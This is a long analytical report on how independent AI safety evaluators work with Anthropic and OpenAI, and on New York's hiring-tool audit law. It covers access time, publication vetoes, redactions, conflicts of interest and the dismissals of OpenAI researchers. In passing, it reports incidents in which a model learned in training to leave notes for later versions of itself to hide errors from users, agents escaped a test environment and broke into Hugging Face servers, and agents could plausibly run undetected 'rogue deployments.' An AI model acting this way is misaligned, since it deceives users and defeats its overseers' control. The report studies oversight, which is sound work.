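The standard's five parts cover how an evaluator works but don't define what result counts as dangerous, so an evaluator could comply with all of them while applying a threshold that the developer wrote.

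Evaluators who write their own standard could make it easy to meet. The standard says 20 business days are often necessary, and developers often allow far less, which is some evidence that the evaluators didn't make it easy. But 20 days isn't a requirement, and an evaluator that gets less time can apparently still comply by disclosing it.

SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 in protecting its questions. It shares one set with nobody and regularly compares models' results on that set with their results on the rest. Developers receive summary scores, so they can't tell which tasks to train for. These precautions would have avoided the main complaint about FrontierMath, that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions.

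### Four days with Astra

The four business days that OpenAI allowed for Astra were a fifth of the AEF-1 norm. SecureBio had access to two versions of an earlier model, GPT-5.5, for eight calendar days (2 to 9 April 2026), compared with six for Astra. Two cases are too few to show a trend, but Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice and that he expects the problem to get worse.

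Evaluators with too little time tend to underestimate how dangerous a model is, because they may miss a dangerous ability but are unlikely to find one that doesn't exist. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on hacking exercises by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI calls such avoidable underestimates a measurement failure, yet its playbook recommends no minimum period of access. The developer controls that period, and SecureBio was given too little time.

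The shortage of time affects some tests more than others. A computer can put thousands of short questions to a model overnight, while people may need days to find the best setup for long tasks and review what the model did. SecureBio's results for GPT-5.5 were less conclusive on tasks that required the model to act over many steps than on tests of knowledge. This is consistent with a shortage of time but could have other causes.

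Commercial deadlines are enough to explain the short window, and nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted to hide a result. OpenAI could measure the harm by giving SecureBio the same version of Astra, without filters, for another 16 business days. If SecureBio reached the same conclusions, the short window would have done little harm.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

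### Who sets the criteria

Evaluators normally choose their own tests. SecureBio, for example, compares models with human experts on its own biology questions. But the developer usually sets the threshold for danger in its safety framework.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 shows how much can depend on the developer's choices. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its test was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months. The model had already saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

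METR found several faults in this survey. The lowest probability that an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%, so all 16 could have put the chance at 40% and still given the most reassuring answer. Anthropic told employees in the introduction that it would use the survey to help rule a higher safety level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Five employees at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but METR saw only summaries of the exchanges.

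METR also disputed Anthropic's threshold, arguing that full automation isn't necessary to create the same dangers. Progress could speed up enough if AI systems did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction of research. An evaluator that only applied Anthropic's threshold would have missed this possibility.

METR's grading scale can also mislead readers. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it makes METR disagree with the report's main conclusion, and "significant" if it creates meaningful uncertainty without doing so. METR found no critical issues because it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but it agreed because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. A reader who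 looked only for critical issues would therefore get too favourable an impression of Anthropic's argument.

Developers can also influence evaluators' methods. In its playbook, OpenAI advises evaluators to choose a harness that suits the claim they want to test. It recommends using the strongest realistic setup to find the most a model can do, holding the tasks, scoring and budget constant when comparing several models, and testing safeguards with attacks as strong as a real adversary could mount.

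Much of this is sound, and the advice doesn't consistently favour OpenAI. A stronger setup makes a model look more capable, which in a safety test may require the company to add safeguards. Excluding successes achieved by cheating makes a model look less capable, and lowered METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 from roughly 13 hours to about 6.

OpenAI's advice about software is less neutral. It asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own coding agent, and suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing different companies' models. Many users work through Codex, so the baseline is informative. But OpenAI may have trained its models to work well in Codex, and a competitor's model may do better with other software. Evaluators could test how much the choice of harness matters by running the same models on Codex and on a harness that no model developer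 built, then checking whether the ranking changes.

OpenAI also hopes that its playbook will inform national and international standards. DiMaggio and Powell's theory suggests that evaluators will readily adopt such advice, because it comes from a company they depend on and addresses an unsettled problem. The playbook leaves open how to test for misalignment, which concerns what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, so evaluators have more freedom to develop their own criteria there.

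### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used them. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, describes a private report for each company. According to METR, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR published. They had no editorial control over the report, but they could leave the exercise silently.

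In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months. It said its wide access let it state these limits on what the agents could do without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

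A company has less power over a report if it can approve only the evidence and not the conclusions. METR could keep a conclusion even if a company withheld the evidence for it, but readers would then have to trust METR. The companies also had less to fear from a joint report than from four separate ones, because METR tried not to invite comparisons. That may have helped persuade all four to take part, but it also means a company with weak safeguards faces little public pressure to improve them.

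The silent exit is more troubling, because it could work like an unpublished credit rating. Outsiders would not know whether a missing company had declined to take part or left because it disliked what METR was finding. There is no sign that any company left this time. METR favours periodic assessments over tests tied to each release, and it could announce which companies had agreed to take part before each round began, so that outsiders would notice if one left.

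Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn about METR's ties to developers. In a post on its security measures, METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover its funding and relationships with developers as well as details of unreleased models. When METR works on an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved know the developer's identity. These precautions are probably a condition of access, but they mean that readers must rely on METR to disclose relevant ties.

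### METR's reviews of Anthropic

On 20 October 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

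The review is good evidence that METR will criticise a company it depends on, and that Anthropic will sometimes allow it to. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The latest appeared about two weeks after the critical one in October 2026, so Anthropic did not immediately end the arrangement. A better test is whether Anthropic gives METR as much access in 2027.

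Published reviews are weaker evidence about reports that companies might have blocked. Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's review in May. METR said it was still piloting the process and wanted future publication reviews to cover only redactions. Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing. It had also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared, whereas a company could veto a secret review without the public noticing.

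If companies can block reports, the published ones are a biased sample. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 reviews, eight of them harsh, and companies block half of the harsh ones. The public sees 16 reviews, four of them harsh, so the share of harsh reviews falls from 40% to 25%. Yet those four look like proof that companies tolerate criticism. As with shopped scores, readers can't correct for this without knowing how many reviews the evaluator began.

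METR has also tended to criticize Anthropic's arguments while accepting its conclusions. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but found parts of the argument weak, and its reviews in May and October followed the same pattern. An honest evaluator would write such reviews if the risk really was low, but a deferential one might too. METR's agreement is easier to trust because it gives reasons others can check, such as the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research. As models become more capable, the argument that their limited capability keeps the risk low will get weaker, and METR will be harder to believe if it still agrees with every conclusion.

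The May review had a modest effect on Anthropic. METR sent the company a list of disagreements in March and a draft in April, and then expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey. METR (2026) then published two reviews, one of the report as received and one that anticipated the corrections, and recommended the first. This was sensible, because otherwise a developer could correct its mistakes before publication and leave readers with a review that hardly mentioned them. But the review could not have delayed the release of Opus 4.6, which the public had already been using for months.

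Anthropic's control over the evidence mattered more in November. Over about 11 weeks, METR had analysed internal data from Anthropic and interviewed employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that the redacted material included some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk.

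The redactions may have been reasonable, since the pace of a company's research is a trade secret, especially just before it goes public. But outsiders can't judge whether the missing findings support METR's conclusions. It would help if METR stated, as SecureBio does, whether redactions materially affected its conclusions. It would be better still if an independent reader could compare the redacted and unredacted versions.

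### Legitimacy and social ties

An outside evaluation can benefit a developer whatever the result, because the company can tell customers and politicians that independent experts examined its model. Those audiences may never learn how little time the experts had. Evaluators who accept poor terms may therefore give a company credibility it hasn't earned and make binding rules seem less urgent.

Evaluators can reply that if they turned down limited tests, there would often be no outside testing. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models. If SecureBio had refused to test Astra, the public would have known less about the model's biological capabilities and would not have heard about the four days.

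That reply applies better to one evaluator than to evaluators as a group. A developer can replace a single evaluator that refuses, but it would struggle to find a replacement if every specialist in the field refused tests shorter than, say, ten business days. It would then have to allow more time or release the model without an expert evaluation to cite. The companies' pledge at the White House in September should have strengthened the evaluators' position, because the companies now need someone to work with.

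Others object to METR's social circle. When Anthropic invited METR to investigate several incidents in September 2026, The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) argued that METR was less independent than advertised. Drawing on the New York Post, the conservative outlet noted that METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, whose head, Paul Christiano, had been a housemate and OpenAI colleague of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Beth Barnes had ties as a student to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Amodei's sister Daniela married Holden Karnofsky, who founded two organisations associated with that movement and now works at Anthropic. The investor David Sacks has also argued that METR is socially and financially close to Anthropic's circle.

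The Blaze gives no example of these ties changing a finding, and its warnings about fraud and globalism go far beyond its evidence. But personal ties create a familiarity threat, and METR has disclosed some of its own. In its defence, METR refuses donations from frontier companies' employees, and it has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning more often than any other developer's. On its list of publications, the closest equivalent for another company is a 2025 review of OpenAI's methods for assessing its gpt-oss models.

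This record makes it less likely that METR goes easy on Anthropic in its findings, but shared beliefs could still influence which questions METR asks. METR focuses on the risk that people will lose control of AI, and Amodei has voiced the same worry. Anthropic may therefore find METR's questions more natural than those of a labour economist or a privacy lawyer.

An evaluator outside this circle may have other ties, as Accenture does through its deal to promote Anthropic's tools. Anthropic could instead give the confidential material behind METR's October review to a second team with a different background and different funders. If that team reached similar conclusions and raised no important questions that METR had left out, METR's social ties would be much less worrying.

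## Evaluators placed inside AI companies since September 2026

Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access that is supposed to be close to an employee's. By contrast, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol from outside, it used the model over the internet, read its raw reasoning, and relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire for other facts about the company.

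According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the company's decisions about building and releasing it, and talk to staff. Anthropic expects them to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which nobody can learn from testing a finished model.

### What insiders can see

Some misbehaviour appears only in training records. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for later versions of itself to hide errors from users. A tester who received only the final model might notice that it sometimes hid errors, but an evaluator inside the company could also find out when this began and whether the training had rewarded it.

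Evaluators inside a company can also study what models do in ordinary work, which is useful because models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control.

Evaluators found new vulnerabilities during two short visits to AI companies. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and in October METR published the results of a similar exercise it carried out at OpenAI with the nonprofit Redwood Research.

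But access is of little use if evaluators don't have enough time to use it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Evaluators who use the developer's own models for such work may also inherit the shared blind spots that Ghanem and Al-Bander described.

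### What closeness costs

An embedded evaluator may share an office for months with the people under assessment and need their help to understand the records, which increases the familiarity threat. Short and colleagues found that even factory auditors, who only visit the sites they assess, reported slightly fewer violations on return visits.

The self-interest threat also grows, because someone who has learned a company's internal systems is an obvious hire for that company. Measures to protect trade secrets could add to the problem. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that companies and evaluators discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. In DeAngelo's theory, the risk of losing other clients keeps an auditor honest. If the restriction applied to a whole organisation, that organisation would have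 no other developer to lose as a client.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is probably that a regulator appoints the examiners and the bank can't remove them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that large banks get rotating teams of examiners, whereas Anthropic had let in six people.

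### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly and promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at his company.

Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, an AI business Accenture had acquired, would lead the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation, though Accenture described the purpose more loosely, as "AI safety". The figure is a forecast of each company's spending, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture.

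Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. It cited the "importance and urgency of this work" but said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic had proposed such funding in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Under the agreement, Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

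Accenture already had a large business relationship with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group, with a consulting practice built around its Claude models and training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. TechInformed reported that Accenture also planned to give tens of thousands of its developers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Accenture as the tool's largest deployment.

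Accenture uses Claude and earns money by helping other businesses use it. Using Claude gives it a good reason to look for faults, but it could lose consulting work if its evaluation frightened businesses away from Claude. It had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Anthropic one, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). That may make it less partial to Anthropic, but a report that alarmed businesses about AI in general would hurt both consulting practices.

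### The researchers' letter

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called in a public letter for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They said that, at a minimum, frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and the evaluator should not accept payment or any other reward that depends on its findings.

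Accenture appears to meet the ownership condition. It is a large listed company, and neither company has described any role for Anthropic in governing Accenture.

Accenture fails the condition on other business, unless "significant" has a very unusual meaning. Anthropic says it chose Accenture because the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform its safety work. Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, similarly said that safety requires technical expertise and an understanding of how people use AI. These are sensible reasons to want Accenture's help, but they don't answer the objection, because Anthropic could have obtained that knowledge from a consultancy that didn't sell services built on Claude.

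Accenture's size is a better defence. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $1 billion in fees, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Arthur Andersen's size didn't protect its audit of Enron, and the managers of the joint business group and of Faculty could have much more at stake than Accenture as a whole.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the condition on rewards is met. Neither company has described a payment that depends on the findings, and Anthropic's direct funding doesn't breach the condition by itself, because the letter's minimum allows a fixed fee. It is less clear whether "other reward" includes the prospect of more work. If it does, almost any evaluator that hopes for a second contract would fail, including Apollo, which charges market prices. Otherwise, the condition leaves the incentive in the retention model largely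 intact.

According to Clubic, Anthropic later published its own requirements, under which an evaluator should hold no shares in Anthropic and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can argue that it is too large to depend on Anthropic financially, but it would have more trouble showing operational independence if tens of thousands of its developers use Claude Code.

An evaluator's right to publish may matter more than the issues above. Anthropic told Reuters in October that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluation firms while those firms learned how its models operate. Faculty, the evaluator with the most other business to protect, may therefore also need Anthropic's permission to publish. A seriously critical report from Faculty, published in full, would greatly reduce doubts about the deal, but a favourable one would be hard to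 interpret because outsiders would not know whether Anthropic had rejected an earlier version.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic gave METR much better terms, but only after a dispute. Amodei had written that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters nevertheless reported that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Three days later, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said the Reuters report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek approval over the full text.

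CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the agreement Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

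METR can use that right to object to warn readers that something important may be missing, as it did in November, but readers can't tell from a warning whether Anthropic was right to redact the material.

METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (their internal design). Anthropic fears that its designs could leak because METR also works with its competitors, but says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it. The team works in isolation, so METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic can't see its material. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer colleagues able to check the team's judgement.

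METR uses its own funding, although Anthropic supplies the desks and computers. It formally meets all the conditions in the researchers' letter, but those conditions don't cover the personal ties that METR's critics object to.

Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rights and access similar to an employee's. SecureBio started in the lowest tier, reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after that review.

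Starting new evaluators on small projects is a reasonable way to build trust. But because Anthropic decides who advances beyond them, it also gives evaluators a reason to make their first review favorable. If Anthropic announced beforehand what an evaluator must do to advance, such as complying with its security rules, advancement would depend less on its reaction to the findings.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

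Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Embedded evaluators rely on conversations with employees like him, so the dismissals affected them even before OpenAI signed its agreements.

The most detailed account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with that person on the Signal app. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

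Korbak and Balesni link their dismissals from OpenAI to contact with outside evaluators. In a post quoted by The Indian Express in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason for his dismissal was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

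Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The three researchers' open letter, described in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

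OpenAI disputes all this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They also cited a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described, and said the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns. OpenAI gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

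Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers had worried that new model designs would make AI systems harder to understand or control, so the same information could be both a trade secret and important evidence about safety. An employee might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. The disappearing messages are weak evidence either way, because people use them both to hide leaks and out of ordinary caution. An independent reader could confidentially compare the messages with OpenAI's rules and report whether the researchers broke those rules and whether OpenAI punished other employees for similar breaches.

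Whichever side is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from cooperating with evaluators. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to third parties. He has a stake in the dispute, and OpenAI says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety groups. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would help both sides, particularly employees who want to cooperate without risking their jobs.

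### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying this would help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

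Apollo published the most detailed terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in his newsletter. Six Apollo researchers will work within OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly act against their developers' intentions. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward this behavior, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detection. Each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

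OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

The rule on employees' statements is stricter. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless Apollo can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

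Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager skipped a safety check before letting staff use a new model. Apollo can publish this if it finds a record of the omission, but otherwise it needs OpenAI to attest that the story is true. This fairly protects OpenAI from rumours and simple mistakes. But conversations can uncover things that leave few records, such as pressure on staff and undocumented decisions. It would help if Apollo reported how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI refused.

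OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). After the October dismissals, an employee with a complaint might well decide not to approach Apollo.

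The other agreements differ in scope:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey. The two have preliminarily agreed on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but not on its scope.
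- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include how test results affect decisions to release a model.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

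Mowshowitz points out that Goodfire's role is closest to consulting. If Goodfire's advice changes how OpenAI trains a model and Goodfire later assesses that model, it would partly be reviewing its own work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If it had accepted, it would have failed the letter's condition on ownership.

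Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI, reports that in many cases the company can also approve each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI may have good security reasons for this. But a developer that approves individual evaluators might not need to interfere with their work, just as Gautier's newspaper had no need to interfere with a critic it had chosen carefully.

### Comparison with Altman's pledge

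Korbak argued, in a post that Boise State Public Radio quoted, that embedded auditing can't achieve its purpose if OpenAI brings in auditors for one defined task and gives them less access than its staff have. He thought Altman had overpromised in September and that OpenAI was quietly abandoning the promise. Balesni recalled that outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access the week he left. He said he had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised so much, and nobody had a good answer.

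They and Wang are in dispute with their former employer, but others have made the same criticism. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments but noted that none of the assessors had the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

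OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have a way to obtain statements from OpenAI about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims. OpenAI also connected the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, which calls for less than Altman had promised.

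Apollo's access is deeper than outside testers have normally had, but narrower than an employee's. An ordinary safety researcher at OpenAI can message a colleague without permission and follow an unexpected problem into another project, but Apollo can investigate one only within the agreed claims, models and periods.

Those limits affect the criteria as well as the findings. METR can decide what to look for in one training run, but its first assessment would not cover a problem in another run. The largest run is an obvious place to search, so the choice does not look like an attempt to hide problems. Still, OpenAI could let METR pick a second run at random from a complete list. If METR found similar problems in both runs, readers would have less reason to worry about the choice.

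The table gives the main terms as they stood in late November 2026.

| Agreement | Who pays | Who chooses | Access | Who can redact or block | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic chose Accenture | Announced as comparable to an employee's, but more limited at first | Anthropic may approve or refuse reports by new evaluation firms | Reports that Anthropic approves |
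| Anthropic and METR | METR, with offices and hardware from Anthropic | Anthropic admitted METR, which controls its methods and conclusions | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, except customer data, legal material and model architecture | Anthropic can redact narrow categories but cannot veto findings | Findings on risks, incidents and company practices, plus any objections to redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Unclear, though Apollo normally charges developers | OpenAI chose Apollo and selects the staff it interviews | Selected models, checkpoints, code and training records for four months | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence and decline to attest to employees' statements | Two reports, with an account of their limits |
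| OpenAI and METR | METR accepts no money from AI companies | OpenAI chose METR, which sets priorities within one training run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information | METR's findings after redaction |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Unclear | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves its materials and contacts | Selected models, alignment tests and results for six weeks | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Findings, except results about internal-only models |
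| OpenAI and Goodfire | Unclear | OpenAI chose Goodfire | Internal workings of models during training | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Some lessons from work mainly meant for OpenAI |

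## Audit laws in operation: hiring tools and large online platforms

METR and Apollo Research can work inside Anthropic and OpenAI only because the companies agreed to it. By contrast, New York City requires independent audits of software that screens job applicants, and the European Union requires them for the largest online platforms. Under both laws, companies still choose and pay their auditors. New York prescribes a single calculation, while the EU requires auditors to judge compliance with dozens of broadly worded duties.

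### New York's independent auditor

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing them in July 2023.

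The rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgement, and they disqualify an auditor for any of three ties:

- It has at any time been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool.
- During the audit, it has an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's vendor.
- During the audit, it has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company.

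The first condition prevents auditors from reviewing their own work. The other two apply only during the audit, so an auditor could have left the employer's staff a month before it began or hope to join a month after it ends. The rules don't limit how many years an auditor may serve the same client, and they don't ban consulting on other matters. Ordinary audit fees evidently don't count as a financial interest, because employers have to arrange their own audits.

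Auditors do not need a licence. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance for employers from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), confirms that the department does not approve auditors.

### The impact ratio

The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

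If a tool advances 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.21 / 0.30, or 0.70. For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to use this measure but sets no minimum score. An employer whose tool scores 0.70 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

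The required audit does not cover age or disability, or whether the tool picks people who do the job well. Comparing the share of each group that scores above the median can also miss large differences among the highest scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers and 80 of them are men, 16% of the men and 4% of the women advance, a ratio of 0.25.

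Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's worked example, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17, who make up 0.7% of the applicants, so an auditor could omit them. The exemption is defensible because, with so few applicants, selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. But the same groups are missing from audit after audit. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) also identifies the coverage of demographic groups as a problem. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas, which sells software for these audits.

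Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the calculation excludes them. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this could change the result. Suppose a tool advances 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black and half of the most-selected group, for a ratio of 0.90. If another 50 applicants of unknown race were all Black and the tool had rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.60. If it had advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

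In the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the worst-case assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is extreme. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest.

### Employers who decide whether the law applies

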